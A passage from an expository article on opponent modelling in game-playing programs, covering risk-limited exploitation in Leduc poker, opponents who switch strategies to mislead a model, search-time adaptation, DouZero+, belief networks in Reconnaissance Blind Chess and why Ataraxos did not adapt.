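Li and Huang instead let the user decide how much the program may risk per hand, and they set this limit at 0.15 chips in Leduc poker. The program starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 broad types of situation. It treats a habit as real only if a confidence interval around the observed frequency lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Its model then uses the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium, so it tends to understate the habit.

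At set points in the match, the program calculates restricted responses to this model for several values of p. Before playing one, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and rejects it if the amount is more than 0.15 chips a hand above the value of the game. Even if the model is wrong, the program's average result can't be more than 0.15 chips a hand below the value of the game, whatever the opponent does, apart from a small numerical error. But this check requires an exact best-response calculation, which is possible only in small games.

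Li and Huang tested the program for 800 hands against each of 24 opponents. Half the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and half deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. In the last fifth of the hands, the program won an average of 0.209 chips a hand more than equilibrium play, or 18% of what a best response would have gained. It made a clear profit against 13 of the 24. Their comparison program, which exploited a weakness fully only after its winnings had confirmed it, gained 0.034 chips a hand.

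Small deviations took a long time to confirm. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs around 1,000 observations of that type of situation to confirm it, and 800 hands provide only tens. In tests against the 12 opponents with small deviations, the program acted on the deviations of one opponent in matches of 800 hands, five in matches of 2,400 and seven in matches of 5,000. Rare blunders are also hard to confirm. In a larger version of Leduc poker, a best response could have won at least 1.3 chips a hand from three opponents, but the program gained nothing in 800 hands because the situation where they blundered came up too rarely.

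### Opponents who mislead the model

Southey and colleagues assume that the opponent's policy stays the same throughout the match, an assumption they call unrealistic. A stranger who suspects that the program is modelling them could play to mislead it.

In the betting example, the stranger can start by bluffing rarely, which loses nothing against a caller who calls half the time. Suppose the caller waits 24 hands, about enough for a 95% confidence interval to exclude b = 1/2, and sees 13 bets. From then on, it folds to every bet as long as the stranger has bet in less than three-quarters of all hands so far. If the stranger now bets every hand, the overall share of bets takes 20 more hands to reach three-quarters. The caller concedes an extra 0.25 pots in each of those hands, or 5 pots in total.

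A method with a sound guarantee can still fail here, because guarantees often depend on the opponent model. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a set of policies that probably includes the opponent's real one and, with high probability, guarantees an average payoff above the minimax value. But after the stranger switches policies, a set based on the first 24 hands no longer contains the current one, so the guarantee no longer applies.

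A limit on risk works better against deception because it doesn't rely on the opponent staying the same. With a limit of 0.05 pots a hand, the caller calls at least 40% of the time and loses at most 1 pot over those 20 hands instead of 5. But if the stranger really does bluff rarely, the caller gains only 0.04 pots a hand instead of 0.20.

Li and Huang tried the same trick on their program. An opponent played badly until the program started to exploit it, then switched to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand over the match, compared with 1.25 without the budget. In three kinds of test with adaptive opponents, covering 12,000 hands of Leduc poker, its average loss never exceeded the limit it had calculated.

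### Adapting within a search

A program playing full-scale poker can't practically recalculate a response to the whole game after every few hands. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Lisý and colleagues propose that it adapt during search instead.

Suppose a stranger calls reasonably in the first round of betting but folds far too often in the second. A search that stops after the first round and forecasts the rest of the hand as if both players were good will miss the benefit of keeping weak hands to bluff with in the second. Forecasts based on a model of the stranger's habits would include that benefit, but they would be wrong if the model were wrong. A restricted response needs both kinds of forecast because it assumes an opponent who sometimes follows the model and sometimes plays freely.

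Another approach is to train a network to adapt, so that it doesn't need to solve anything during play. *StratFormer* (2026) does this in Leduc poker, using opponents built from an equilibrium policy for training. A stranger who differs from all these opponents could still mislead the network.

### Dou dizhu and a chess variant

Some programs described as doing "opponent modelling" don't model the opponent they are facing. *DouZero+* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extends DouZero, the self-trained program for *dou dizhu*, with a network that predicts the next player's cards. That network learned from DouZero+'s own self-play games, so, like Ataraxos's belief network, it can form false beliefs when it plays against anyone else.

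Zhao and colleagues first let the program see the next player's real cards to test how much knowing them could help. The improvement was larger for the two peasants, who can use the information both to block the landlord and to help each other. In games against the original DouZero, predicted cards also helped mainly the peasants. Knowing the cards may help the landlord less because a landlord with a weak hand often loses anyway.

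DouZero+ later reached first place among more than 400 programs on the Botzone website and held it for several months, while DouZero ranked about 20th. Most of the other programs follow hand-written rules, so they were strangers to DouZero+. But DouZero+ also had a second new network, which selected evenly matched deals for training, and this helped more than the card predictions did. The ranking therefore doesn't show how well those predictions worked against strangers.

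In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, players can't see the enemy pieces. On each turn, a player inspects one three-by-three area of the board before moving. The player can list every position that fits what they have seen, but this list averages about 1,100 positions. *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) uses data from real opponents, in 582,450 recorded games, to train a network to judge which positions are likely. The network receives the player's observations and, if the opponent is one of the 50 most common in the data, the opponent's name.

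In games it had not been trained on, the network ranked the true position first 52.91% of the time. It did so 93% of the time against a program called *attacker*, which follows a few fixed plans, but only 39% of the time against StrangeFish2, the strongest program on the public leaderboard. Ranking positions by how good they were for the opponent, according to the chess program Stockfish, was much less accurate overall. This method assumes only that opponents make strong moves.

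Bertram and colleagues then built a player that uses Stockfish to evaluate moves in each possible position and averages the results using the network's weights. It did best when it gave likely positions much more weight without relying only on the most likely one. With nearly equal weights, it did much worse against *attacker* because it no longer prepared for attacks that were predictable from the data. The best version ranked fifth on the leaderboard. StrangeFish2 ranked higher even though its evaluation was worse at identifying the true position, so more accurate beliefs about the board were not enough to make the stronger player.

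The network learned these habits before the match, from games by many of the programs it later faced. This avoids the problem of learning from a few dozen hands, but it doesn't help with a new opponent. A known opponent can also change. Bertram and colleagues point out that some of the top names in their data cover dozens of versions of a program that differ in strength. Their player also has no safeguard against an opponent who knows what the network predicts and does something else.

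### Why Ataraxos did not adapt

Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer 20 times without using earlier games to adapt to him in later ones. One good reason not to adapt is that 20 games provide little data. Suppose he had put his Flag on the left in 14 of them. A player with no preference would have about a 6% chance of putting it there at least 14 times, so even after the last game the program couldn't have been confident that he preferred the left. It would have learned even less about rare setups or how he moves particular pieces. An adaptive program could start with a prior based on many other people's games, but Ataraxos was trained without any human games.

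Checking how risky an adaptation would be is also impractical in a large game. Li and Huang's safety calculation goes through all of Leduc poker in about three milliseconds, but nobody can do the same for Stratego. Sokota and colleagues found that even their ordinary search became much weaker when it moved too far from the trained policy, so a search built around an uncertain model of one person could easily do more harm than good.

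The model would also have to cover how Niemeijer arranges his pieces and how he moves them. Even belief fine-tuning would need such a model first.

Vincent de Boer reasonably considered the fixed policy a large handicap, but the policy also protected the program. If Ataraxos had adapted, Niemeijer could have used one style of setup for several games, waited for the program to adjust to it, and then switched. That plan could not have worked against Ataraxos because the program did not use his earlier games.
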